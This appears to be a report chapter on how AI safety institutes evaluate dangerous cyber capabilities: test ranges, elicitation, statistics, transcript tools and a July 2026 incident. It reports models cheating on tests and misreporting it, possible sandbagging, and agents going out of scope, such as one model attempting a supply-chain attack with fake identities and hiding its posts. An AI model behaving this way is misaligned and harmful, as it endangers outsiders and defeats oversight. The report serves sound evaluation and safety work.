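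AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, told The Guardian, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido* reports that AISI tested the model on 10–13 November, shortly before OpenAI released it.

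| Model | Completed attempts that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

The widely reported time of about five hours comes from GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest attempt, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median of 15.4 hours is a better guide to how long the model usually takes. An unrelated fault in AISI's computers cut short a twelfth attempt by GPT-6 Astra, so AISI left it out of the results.

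At the median cost, 12 attempts by GPT-6.2 Astra come to about $2,000. Even if the true total was several times higher, it would be small compared with the pay of a team that worked on the range for five months. An institute therefore has little reason to save money by running fewer attempts at a test like this.

A misconfigured router let the models reach protected internal systems directly. AISI had intended them to break into the company's outer systems first. The results are therefore good evidence of what the models could do after a break-in, but much weaker evidence that they could break in from outside. The easier start does not fully explain the results, since GPT-5.6 Sol presumably had the same advantage and still failed every time.

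According to Diario TI, the NCSC had reviewed the design and found no complete route to the goal, and AISI's own checks missed the router mistake. Reviewers can't find a fault in a plan if engineers introduce it when they build the range, so someone also has to attack the finished range before its results count. AI models could do some of that work. AISI's engineers had used them in July 2026 to look for similar mistakes in the institute's own research platform.

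Besides the missing security team and the disabled safeguards, the test differed from a real attack in other ways. AISI had turned off one of Windows' protections because it worked poorly on simulated machines. The software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. The NCSC still used the test to urge organisations to review their defences.

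Some of the test conditions, however, made the models look weaker. AISI said that better scaffolds, a bigger budget or a person steering the agent could improve the results. It also kept the range disconnected from the internet, so the agents could not look things up as real attackers can. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) shows why this precaution matters, disclosing that agents in a July cyber test had acted against real organisations.

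Leaving out a planned route made the Zero Energy result more convincing but would have made a failure hard to interpret. When a model fails on The Last Ones, evaluators can see where it stopped on a route they know works. If every model had failed on Zero Energy, AISI could not have been sure whether the models were too weak or the network had no way through. Designers of such a test would benefit from having human experts attempt it for a fixed number of days, because even if the experts fail, evaluators will have something to compare the models with.

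### Comparing models in the NIST tradition

AISI's method starts from a harm, but an institute can also run several systems through the same tests and report which perform better. NIST has long done this, for example with facial recognition software. In 2025, CAISI began publishing similar comparisons of Chinese and American AI models.

CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, included 41 tasks in which models had to turn a software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, which would let an attacker take over the target. The models most capable at cyberattacks achieved it on 20 tasks on average. CAISI also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, a range that its British counterpart had already built and used.

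A comparison like this doesn't need an agreed danger threshold, so it is useful while none exists. It can also help a government estimate how long it has to prepare. In July 2026 AISI compared leading models that anyone can download with closed models, which companies keep on their own servers. A company can monitor the users of a closed model or cut them off, but it can't do either with a model people have downloaded. The best downloadable models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier. During most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

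For a fair comparison, evaluators should give every model the same tools, time and budget. To judge a danger, though, they should give each model whatever brings out its best performance, which may mean a different scaffold for each one. AISI lists how much effort to spend on each model as an unresolved question, because the choice affects how comparable the results are. An institute with enough time could publish two scores, one under common conditions and one after trying to get the best performance from each model.

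Comparisons also lose their value if one developer has seen the questions. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation of July 2026 uses held-back data, which is test material that developers have not been able to train on. Otherwise, a model may score well because its training data included the answers, and this is hard to tell from the score. Outsiders can't check held-back questions for mistakes, however, so the evaluator has to be more careful about them. One compromise is to publish a small sample and replace part of the hidden set each year.

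A third way for a small centre to get a test is to have a company write a large set of questions, so that the centre can spend its own time interpreting the answers. DualChem, a chemistry benchmark that Scale AI published through its partnership with CAISI, is an example. CAISI would still need a risk model to judge whether a higher score means that a would-be poisoner is closer to succeeding.

### Whether new tests can keep pace

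Zero Energy took five months to build. According to CursDeGuvernare's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, no publicly released model had finished The Last Ones before April 2026, and GPT-6 Astra, which went on to solve Zero Energy, came out only five months later. If an institute starts building a new test only when models have beaten the old one, the new test may be out of date by the time it is finished.

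A rough calculation shows how far ahead designers have to aim. Suppose that models can now complete tasks that take an expert H hours, and that this length doubles every D months. If a test takes B months to build and should stay useful for another L months, its hardest tasks need to take an expert about:

H × 2^((B + L)/D) hours

In November 2025 AISI estimated a doubling time of 8 months for cyber tasks. If H was 10 hours, and a test took five months to build and had to stay useful for a year, designers would have aimed for tasks of about 44 hours. In February 2026 AISI cut its estimate to 4.7 months, which raises the target to about 123 hours, or three working weeks. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded even this trend. AISI couldn't tell whether this was a one-off or the start of a faster trend, so the formula gives designers only a rough idea of how long the tasks should be.

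Checking such long tasks also takes a lot of expert time. Three experts attempting one 123-hour task would spend nine weeks on it between them, and an institute needs more than one task. Human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty in any case, because models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, and can easily do others that people find hard.

Partial scores make a hard test informative before any model can finish it. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, a cyberattack test, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Counting only complete attacks would have given Opus 4.6 a zero, without showing how far it got.

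They would also have seen progress as more sudden than it was, because a modest improvement at each step can greatly raise the chance of finishing all 32. Suppose a model has the same chance of getting through each step, and one failure ends the attempt. If that chance is 90 per cent, the model finishes about 3 per cent of the time. At 95 per cent it finishes 19 per cent of the time, and at 98 per cent a little over half.

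Real steps are not equally hard, however, and a model might complete 22 easy ones but be unable to complete the next. Evaluators should therefore record which step stopped each attempt as well as how many steps came before it. If five models from different companies have all stopped at the same step, the first model to get past it deserves attention even if it completes barely more steps on average than they did.

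Another precaution is to keep some tests in reserve that are well beyond current models. The security company Irregular does this with its FrontierCyber tasks, which use real software and hardware and come in four grades. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Irregular's report, shows that the model succeeded on 63 per cent of the easy challenges, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, but none of the "Elite" ones. Astra did better on the hard challenges than on the medium ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol had scored between 14 and 17 per cent on all three lower grades. The grades evidently did not match how difficult the tasks were for the models, so an institute should not assume that its reserve tests will stay beyond new models just because its experts find them hard.

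As far as its public statements show, AISI had no harder test in reserve in late 2026, since Zero Energy was its hardest range so far. An institute that wants such a reserve has to start building the next test while models are still failing the current one. This is difficult to justify to a finance ministry, because the current test will still seem adequate.

Limiting how much computing a model may use can make an old test last longer, but an attacker with more money can exceed the limit. AISI's research in 2026 found that raising these limits changed both the measured capability of agents and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A fixed limit is useful for comparing models over time, as long as evaluators also make some attempts with a much higher one.

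Open-ended tasks like Zero Energy should stay difficult for longer, because a model can't simply learn the expected route. They also let evaluators see behaviour that nobody planned for. Both Astra models, for example, formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools. But these tasks are slow to build, and partial scores are harder to give without a known route. In 2024, AISI left open whether to concentrate on narrow tasks or larger, more realistic ones. Its experience in 2026 suggests that giving up either would be a mistake. Short tasks are practical to run on every new version of a model, but only the larger ones still challenge the best models.

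An institute can sometimes make a test harder without building a new network. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of Zero Energy and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. AISI could also add a security team, human or AI, and measure how long a model goes unnoticed. That would reuse most of the five months' work and begin to show how these models perform when someone is trying to stop them, which is the largest gap in the current results.

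## Checking that a result can be trusted

Testers evaluating a model may miss something it can do or credit it with an ability it doesn't have, and they can't tell which from the score alone. But they know what usually causes these errors and can check for each cause before they report a finding.

### Missing what the model can do

Elicitation means trying to get the best performance a model is capable of, and too little of it can make a dangerous model look safe. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes how much a score can understate a model's ability. In one public benchmark, OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5 per cent of the examples of a common software flaw. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model a better scaffold, and it exploited 71 per cent on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several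 attempts.

Signs of weak elicitation usually appear in the records of failed attempts. The model may have refused, misread the instructions or given up when a tool crashed. Another sign is a score that keeps rising as evaluators improve the prompts and tools. If three days of this work raised a score from 30 to 45 per cent, a fourth day would probably raise it further, so evaluators should report that the score was still rising.

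Staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI) try to raise a model's score by rewriting the prompts, adjusting settings such as "temperature" (which controls how varied the answers are), training the model further on similar tasks, getting round its safeguards and building scaffolds. They do more specialised work if the attacker in the risk model is determined and well funded. AISI admitted in 2024 that it was far from getting as much out of a model as such an attacker could. In July 2025 it published a structured protocol for elicitation experiments.

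Limiting how much computing a model can use during a test can also hide its abilities. AISI found this in 2026 tests that covered software engineering, mathematics and healthcare as well as cyber security.

### Tuning on the test and questions seen before

Elicitation can also make a score too high if evaluators tune their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. Suppose a model has a 40 per cent chance of solving any task, whatever the prompt. An evaluator tries 20 prompts on the same 50 tasks and keeps the best. By luck alone, the best prompt will score about 53 per cent. On 50 new tasks it will probably fall back to about 40.

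AISI's split between tasks for tuning and tasks for the final score prevents this only if the two sets really differ. If a designer writes ten versions of one puzzle and puts five in each set, the evaluators will in effect have tuned on the test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including the UK and the US. Its guidance, *Best Practice* (2026), also advises evaluators to record every change they make to a test, why they made it and how it affected the score.

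Contamination has a similar effect, but it happens before the evaluator sees the model. If the test questions were in the training data, the model may have memorized the answers. For example, a model that could answer half of 100 questions without having seen them, but was trained on 20 of them and gets all those right, will score about 60 instead of 50.

Evaluators can look for contamination by writing new questions of the same kind and difficulty as the old ones. If the model does much worse on the new questions, it has probably seen the old ones. The network also points out that a model trained on the format of a benchmark may do better on it than on unfamiliar tasks, even if it has not memorised the answers.

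The usual protection is to keep questions or answers private. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation, which uses held-back data, will start with large models that handle both images and text, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. However, questions may not stay private if a company logs them during a test.

### Graders that disagree with experts

AISI checks its autograders, the AI models that mark open answers, against human experts. The comparison can also help correct a score. Suppose the experts find that the autograder accepts 90 per cent of correct answers and 20 per cent of wrong ones. If it accepts 55 per cent of a new model's answers, the true share of correct answers is about 50 per cent, because 0.9 × 50 + 0.2 × 50 = 55.

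The correction fails if the error rates change. A newer model's wrong answers may sound more convincing. If the autograder now accepts 30 per cent of them, the same 55 per cent would mean that only about 42 per cent of the answers were correct. Experts should therefore mark a fresh sample of answers from each important new model rather than rely on a year-old check.

In 2025 AISI published *LLM judges on trial*, a statistical framework for assessing an autograder's reliability and answering the main research question in the same analysis.

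The network warns that automatic marking also creates pressure to measure whatever a machine can easily score. A program can check whether a model gives the correct boiling point of a solvent much more easily than whether its advice would rescue a failed experiment, but the advice matters more to someone trying to make a poison. The network therefore wants evaluators to decide explicitly whether automatic marking suits each test.

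### Reaching the score by an unintended route

An agent can sometimes reach a test's goal without using the skill the test is supposed to measure. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as taking a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. AISI uses the word without implying that the model meant to deceive anyone.

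In July 2026 AISI reported that all five models it had checked for cheating had attempted it in cyber tests. The models came from OpenAI and Anthropic, and GPT-5.4 tried to cheat in 14.1 per cent of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks the rate depends heavily on how a company trains its model.

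Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. The models' answers did not consistently disclose the cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it. AISI used another AI model to monitor the full record of each attempt, and tested that monitor on examples of cheating that people had found. The monitor may still have missed some cases, so AISI treats its measured rates of cheating as lower bounds.

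AISI's staff also read transcripts, the records of what an agent wrote and did, for every capability evaluation they publish. AISI knows of no successful cheating by a model in its published results, but some may have gone unnoticed. Checking takes time, and AISI worries that faster releases will leave evaluators too little of it.

CAISI has had the same problem, which Hamin and Edelman wrote about for the centre in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (December 2025). CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* adds that staff had used AI tools to find and fix examples of it in the centre's own tests.

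Evaluators then have to decide what to do with the score. Suppose a model passes 50 of 100 tasks, and reviewers find that it passed eight of those 50 through an unintended shortcut. Counting the eight as failures gives 42 per cent. Leaving them out gives 42 of 92, about 46 per cent. Neither is quite right, because the model might have solved some of the eight properly if the shortcut hadn't been there. The best remedy is to close the shortcut and run those tasks again. If there isn't time, the report should give both figures.

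### Models that recognise a test

A model that recognises a test might behave differently than in ordinary use. Barnett and Thiergart worry most about "sandbagging", in which a model deliberately does badly on a test of a dangerous skill and its developer then applies safeguards that are too weak.

Some evidence suggests that models could recognise a test. In April 2026 AISI described an agent that it had put in an isolated environment on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial precautions, the agent identified the institute by name and one of the human operators. That doesn't show that an agent would use such knowledge to deliberately underperform.

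Evaluators can look for mentions of a test in the model's written reasoning, or compare how it behaves in an obviously artificial task and in a more realistic one. Neither check is conclusive. In December 2025 AISI published a comparison of ten methods of detecting sandbagging. It used an "auditing game", in which one team prepares some models to underperform and another tries to find them.

When a model recognises that it is being tested, this undermines tests of behaviour more than tests of ability. A model that completes a difficult hacking task has the skill whether or not it knew it was being tested. But if a model obeys its instructions in a test it recognised, evaluators learn little about whether it would obey them elsewhere.

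### Faults in the test environment

A fault in a test can raise or lower a model's score. The misconfigured router in AISI's Zero Energy range made the start of the attack easier. In another AISI cyber test, a configuration mistake made the task impossible. Mistakes that make a task impossible are harder to notice, because the model's failure looks just like a lack of ability.

Time limits can have the same effect. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on the official leaderboard of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of computer tasks. Transluce's *Diagnosing a performance regression on Terminal-Bench with Docent* (2026) reports a rerun in which the newer model was 11.4 points behind. The newer model ran out of time in 49 per cent of its attempts, compared with 29 per cent for the older one. The instructions never mentioned a time limit. The newer model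 was 7 points ahead on the tasks where neither model ran out of time.

That last comparison has a weakness too, because it leaves out the longest tasks, where the newer model might really be worse. A fairer test would tell both models about the limit or give them more time. Still, anyone who read only the leaderboard would have concluded that the model had got worse, when the limit probably caused its lower score.

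*Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that agent tests are especially prone to such faults because they depend on so many pieces of software. Before testing a model, evaluators can check that the environment still works by running a known solution through it. They should repeat this check after each software update and look closely at any task that every model fails.

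### Reading what the agent did

Transcripts can help with nearly all these problems. The AI Security Institute usually reports the share of tasks an agent solved, but its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* warns that an average alone can hide important differences. *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, also from the institute, recommends using transcripts to find out why an agent succeeded or failed, as well as how often.

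Transcripts are hard to read in full because they can be very long. One run that AISI researchers studied in 2026 produced about 13 million tokens. If a token is three-quarters of a word, a person would need about 650 hours, or 16 working weeks, to read it at 250 words a minute. AISI's tool Scout lets other AI models do the first reading. According to Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, users can search thousands of transcripts for refusals, badly configured environments and signs that a model recognised a test. They can also check the tool's accuracy on examples that people have labelled.

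On 7 October 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) released Transect, a tool that builds on Scout and turns a long transcript into one interactive report (*Transect*, 2026). Evaluators first write the categories of activity they want to identify. The software then extracts facts, such as how many tokens the agent used at each point, and AI judges label what the agent was doing. The facts and labels appear on a single timeline, and a reviewer can go from any label to the passage it is based on.

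*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) analyses a 13-million-token run in which an agent based on Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The agent started 79 helper agents, which produced 89 per cent of the tokens. A timeline of the run showed a lot of operational work and writing but little sustained effort to form hypotheses, which good science arguably needs. An evaluator who marked only the finished paper could easily have missed this.

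AI judges make mistakes, and evaluators can change the result by choosing a different judge or different categories, so Transect records these choices. It can also run one judge several times, or run several judges, and show how much their labels agree. Agreement doesn't make a label correct, though, because judges may all misapply a badly defined category in the same way. Only a comparison with a human expert's labels would reveal that mistake. *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, by Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, also warns that the tools for reviewing agents need to be evaluated themselves.

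### What ten runs can show

Even a perfect test gives different results on different days, because a model doesn't do the same thing each time. On AISI's range The Last Ones, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and its newer checkpoint in 6 of 10. Ten attempts each are too few to be sure that the success rate doubled.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a confidence interval. If evaluators repeated the whole experiment many times and calculated a 95 per cent interval each time, about 95 per cent of the intervals would contain the model's true success rate. The Wilson interval suits small numbers of runs. If p is the observed success rate and n is the number of runs, it is:

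[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 per cent interval, z is 1.96. With 3 successes in 10, the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11 to 60 per cent. With 6 in 10, it gives about 31 to 83 per cent. A true rate of 45 per cent is well within both intervals.

Overlapping intervals don't prove that two models are equal, so it's better to compare them directly. The two versions succeeded in 9 of 20 runs in total, one in 3 and the other in 6. If they were equally good, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 37 per cent of the time. These two results alone therefore don't establish an improvement, but the newer checkpoint's success on Cooling Tower makes a real one more likely.

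More runs would help. The table shows what would happen if the success rates stayed at 30 and 60 per cent.

| Runs of each version | Successes, older version | 95% interval | Successes, newer version | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 11–60% | 6 | 31–83% |
| 40 | 12 | 18–45% | 24 | 45–74% |
| 100 | 30 | 22–40% | 60 | 50–69% |

With 40 runs each, the intervals still just touch, but a gap this large would occur by chance only about 1 per cent of the time. The cost of extra runs varies widely. An attempt at Zero Energy cost at most a few hundred dollars on average, while Chen and colleagues mention agents that cost tens of thousands of dollars to evaluate on another cyber benchmark.

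Repeating a task does not show how a model would perform on other tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of all hacking tasks and never solves the rest. If an evaluator who could afford 100 runs tried 100 tasks once each, the score would typically be within about 5 points of the true 50 per cent. If the evaluator instead tried 10 tasks ten times each, the typical error would be about 16 points, because the repeats would add no information. Real models are less consistent, so some repeats are useful, but many institutes would learn more by adding tasks.

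More runs and more tasks reduce only the error that comes from chance. If a tool is broken, the result of a thousand runs will be very precise but still wrong.

An average can also hide how reliable a model is. A model with a 50 per cent chance of solving each task has the same average as one that always solves half the tasks and never solves the others. But if each model gets ten attempts at every task, the first will solve nearly all of them at least once, while the second will still solve only half. AISI often reports the share of tasks a model solves at least once in k attempts, called "pass@k". This suits a risk model in which an attacker can keep trying, but a company that wants to rely on an agent needs to know how often it succeeds the first time.

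### Statistical models and NIST's guidance

Hierarchical models are statistical methods that use the structure of a test, in which runs belong to tasks and tasks belong to subjects. A simple version assumes:

log-odds of success = the AI model's ability − the task's difficulty

The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The chance of success is 50 per cent when ability equals difficulty, and about 73 per cent when ability is one unit higher. The method estimates all abilities and difficulties together, so it can allow for one AI model having attempted harder tasks than another.

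The method also makes small samples less misleading. If an AI model solves all four tasks in one subject but only half the tasks in similar subjects, the method estimates the model's success rate in the first subject at somewhat below 100 per cent. AISI released its own software for this, HiBayES, in 2025.

NIST published a report on such methods, AI 800-3, in early 2026. It applied generalized linear mixed models, a family that includes the simple version above, to the results of 22 leading AI models on three public benchmarks. In many cases, the mixed models estimated uncertainty more precisely than current techniques. ExecutiveGov notes that this depends on evaluators specifying the statistical model correctly. If the model's assumptions are wrong, its intervals will be wrong too, even if they look precise.

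The report also distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider set of questions they represent. Repeating the same questions improves only the estimate of the first. An institute usually cares about the second, since no attacker will ask exactly the questions in its test.

A companion document, AI 800-2, covers choosing an automated benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced the first public draft on 30 January 2026 and asked for comments by 31 March. The guidance is voluntary and draws on CAISI's experience of testing leading models. In July 2026 the international network was still citing the draft.

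Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) urged NIST to consider research on how reliable agents are. CAISI expects to write further guidelines for other types of evaluation, which would be useful because the problems in testing agents and safeguards are less settled than those in testing with question sets.

### Testing together

A different institute can also check a result by repeating the test. The international network that wrote the 2026 guidance began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US.

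That same month, members held their first joint exercise, testing Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on academic knowledge, on answering from a given text without inventing things, and on its performance in several languages. A later exercise tested the safeguards of two models that anyone can download, Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2, in ten languages, including Japanese, Malay, Kiswahili and Telugu. In July 2025 AISI reported on a third exercise, which tested agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber security threats.

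The joint exercises were meant more to improve methods than to produce scores. Two institutes can easily think they are running the same test when one allows more attempts, uses a different temperature or has a stricter autograder. The Terminal-Bench case shows how much such differences can matter. The gap between two OpenAI models was 6.5 points on the official leaderboard and 11.4 in Transluce's rerun. If two institutes get different scores in a joint exercise, they can compare their settings and transcripts until they find out why.

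Testing in several languages makes results harder to trust. A translator may turn a blunt request into a polite one, and the model may then answer a question it would have refused in English. An autograder may also mark less accurately in Telugu than in English, so an apparent difference in safety could come from marking errors. An institute needs fluent speakers of the language to tell whether the difference is real.

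This gave smaller institutes something to contribute, since neither AISI nor CAISI could easily judge answers in ten languages on its own. In return, a small institute could run tests that it had no staff to design, and compare its results with those of more experienced teams. A new evaluator that gets 40 per cent when three other institutes get about 60 has found a mistake before any decision depends on it.

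The network's guidance is useful to such institutes for the same reason. It is written for outside evaluators who use existing tests, and it advises them to mark every model's answers in the same way even if they prompt the models differently. But it leaves out agents, safeguards, uplift studies and the interpretation of results, so a small institute could follow all of it and still not know how to test an agent or what to tell its minister about the results.

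### Proving that a model can't do something

Even after all these checks, a model's failure on a test is weaker evidence about its abilities than a success, which is one reason not to certify models as safe. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but not an upper bound, because evaluators have no principled way to tell when they have seen its best performance.

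This matters for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 AISI published a template for one kind, the "inability" argument, which is meant to show that a system lacks the skills for cyberattacks. Barnett and Thiergart's objection is to this kind of argument, which treats a system's failure in a test as evidence of safety.

When tests fail to find a dangerous skill, that is still some evidence that the model lacks it. Suppose an institute thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that a model has the skill, and its tests would detect the skill 80 per cent of the time. If the tests find nothing, the chance falls to about 17 per cent. If they would detect it only 20 per cent of the time, the chance falls to about 44 per cent. The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether anyone can estimate how often the tests would detect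 a skill that a model has. Auditing games are one way to try to estimate this, although models that people have altered to underperform may be easier or harder to catch than a model that learned to do so in training.

Barnett and Thiergart accept that the problem is smaller when the danger is human misuse. Evaluators then only have to be better than the attackers at getting results from the model, and they may have a helpful-only version that attackers lack. Evaluators could probably outdo amateurs, but perhaps not a hostile state. They lose most of their advantage if anyone can download the model or if someone steals it.

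If the danger is a model acting on its own, it isn't enough for testers to be better than human attackers at drawing out its abilities. The model might use abilities that no person had found a way to bring out, or behave well only when it recognises a test. Barnett and Thiergart argued in 2024 that no amount of the same kind of testing would solve this. Later work on detecting sandbagging is an attempt to reduce the problem, but it has not given institutes an upper bound on what a model can do.

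A model that fails a task in all ten attempts may still be able to do it. The 95 per cent Wilson interval for its success rate runs from 0 to 28 per cent. A model that succeeds in 10 per cent of attempts on average has a 35 per cent chance of failing all ten of an evaluator's runs, but an attacker who could make 50 attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once.

AISI called the Zero Energy results a lower bound, and it describes its cheating rates in the same way. AISI and CAISI labelled their joint assessment of Kimi K3 "preliminary". An institute that finds nothing alarming can be just as careful. It can write, for example, that the model did not complete the attack in ten attempts, and then give the budget, the tools, the state of the safeguards and the number of days its staff spent on elicitation. Those tests would not support the claim that the model cannot carry out the attack.

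## Running dangerous tests without doing harm

To find out the most a model can do, evaluators switch off its safeguards, give it tools and let it work alone for hours, which makes the test more dangerous. An agent that can break into a simulated network may also be able to break into a real one, whose owners haven't agreed to the test. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler compared one such accident to a new aeroplane crashing on a test flight and hitting people who weren't passengers.

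AISI had an accident of this kind in July 2026, when agents in one of its tests tried to deceive and attack real people.

### The July 2026 incident

On 25 July AISI began a routine evaluation to compare a new cyber range with an existing one. It tested seven models in 122 runs across the two ranges. The agents had to break into simulated networks and find a hidden piece of data. AISI gave them internet access, as a real attacker would have, and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks.

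In 10 of the runs, agents acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people rely on. It submitted the code to an open-source project and created fake identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

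Mythos 5 acted outside the test in 9 of its 43 runs (21 per cent). GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 1 of its 35 runs, taking both of its actions in that run. These rates are a poor guide to how often the models would do this again, because the runs influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused its accounts. According to OpenAI (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol used an access token that another company's agent had left in public view.

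On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The evaluation team began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and soon found the malicious code. AISI declared a security incident, stopped all related evaluations, disabled its own staff's access to the most capable models and isolated the machines. It had ended every run within an hour of the alert. Over the following days, staff searched the records of all 122 runs, partly with automated tools.

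AISI notified OpenAI on 3 August and published its account the next day. Before publishing, it also notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, and the two worked together to remove what the agents had left behind. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations for about two months, and by 1 October it was ready to resume most of its testing.

Containment took one hour from the alert, but the agents had been acting against outsiders at various times since Saturday 25 July, and nobody noticed until Tuesday. Live monitoring could have saved up to three days, compared with the minutes that a faster response to the alert would have saved.

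### What AISI had assumed

AISI had accepted the risk of internet access when it tested earlier, weaker models, and it admitted that it did not revisit this judgement quickly enough. It already used fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations, but had left agents' connections open in its cyber ranges to keep them realistic.

AISI also ran the agents on isolated virtual machines, and none tried to break out or attack the institute's own systems. But the isolation mainly protected AISI, and people outside had to rely on their own caution. AISI acknowledged that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases.

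Another assumption was that models with alignment training would leave outsiders alone without being told to. The prompt named the networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. The law firm Pinsent Masons notes that AISI's technical report listed this among five possible contributing factors.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested how much a clearer warning might have helped in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took Mythos 5's run to the point where it was about to submit the malicious code, edited the summary of its earlier work, and let it continue. A simulator supplied the results of the model's actions so that nothing reached the internet.

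The edits included up to 16 signs that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Mythos 5 attacked every time, even with all 16. When the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person. After they added a section with instructions not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 attempts (95 per cent Wilson interval about 4 to 30 per cent).

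A plain prohibition would probably have prevented most of the attacks, but evaluators could not have relied on it alone. The result may understate the prohibition's effect, since a model might follow it more reliably when it appears in the main instructions than in a summary.

Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in conditions where, when asked, they said an attack would cause real harm. But when Anthropic replayed the original run from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack 83 per cent of the time, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

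AISI had also wrongly assumed that its task was set up correctly. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt made it look as if the agent could succeed only by going outside the test. AISI thinks that near-impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but this can't be the whole explanation, because some agents went outside the test even with correct instructions.

Two earlier incidents were warnings. In April, AISI had reported that an agent in an isolated environment worked out whose platform it was on. On 20 July, OpenAI found that its own agents had probably attacked the company Hugging Face during a cyber test. AISI's evaluation began five days later. That left little time to redesign a test, but the team could have postponed the runs or switched off the internet connection if it had heard the news in time.

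### What AISI was prepared for

AISI handled the hours after the alert well, probably largely because of earlier routine work. It had a security team watching its systems, evaluators used to reading agents' transcripts, and full records of its runs. It needed those records to count the 19 actions and check whether other runs had gone wrong.

AISI's existing relationships with developers also helped. AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the complete transcripts, and that a larger group could read versions with sensitive information removed. If the two had never worked together, they would have had to build the trust needed for this agreement during the investigation.

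AISI was much less prepared to notice trouble. The monitoring that raised the alarm detected unusual traffic in general and was not designed to follow an evaluation as it ran. It caught this agent because the agent used Tor. AISI might have taken longer to find the agent if it had used only ordinary connections.

### Three changes

AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes the changes the institute made, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), before resuming its highest-risk tests. AISI tightened control of internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs evaluations.

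A team that wants internet access now has to justify it. AISI is also building finer network controls into its cyber ranges, but a simple list of approved websites would not have been enough in July. Such a list would probably have included GitHub, which is an obvious source of tools but also hosted the project that Mythos 5 attacked. It is safer to copy the necessary tools into the range beforehand, so that the agent doesn't need a connection.

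The new monitoring can flag or block an action during the test. Suppose a monitor catches nine out of ten out-of-scope actions, and an agent attempts 17 of them. If the monitor only blocks what it catches, there is an 83 per cent chance that at least one action gets through. If it also ends the run at the first catch, that chance falls to 10 per cent.

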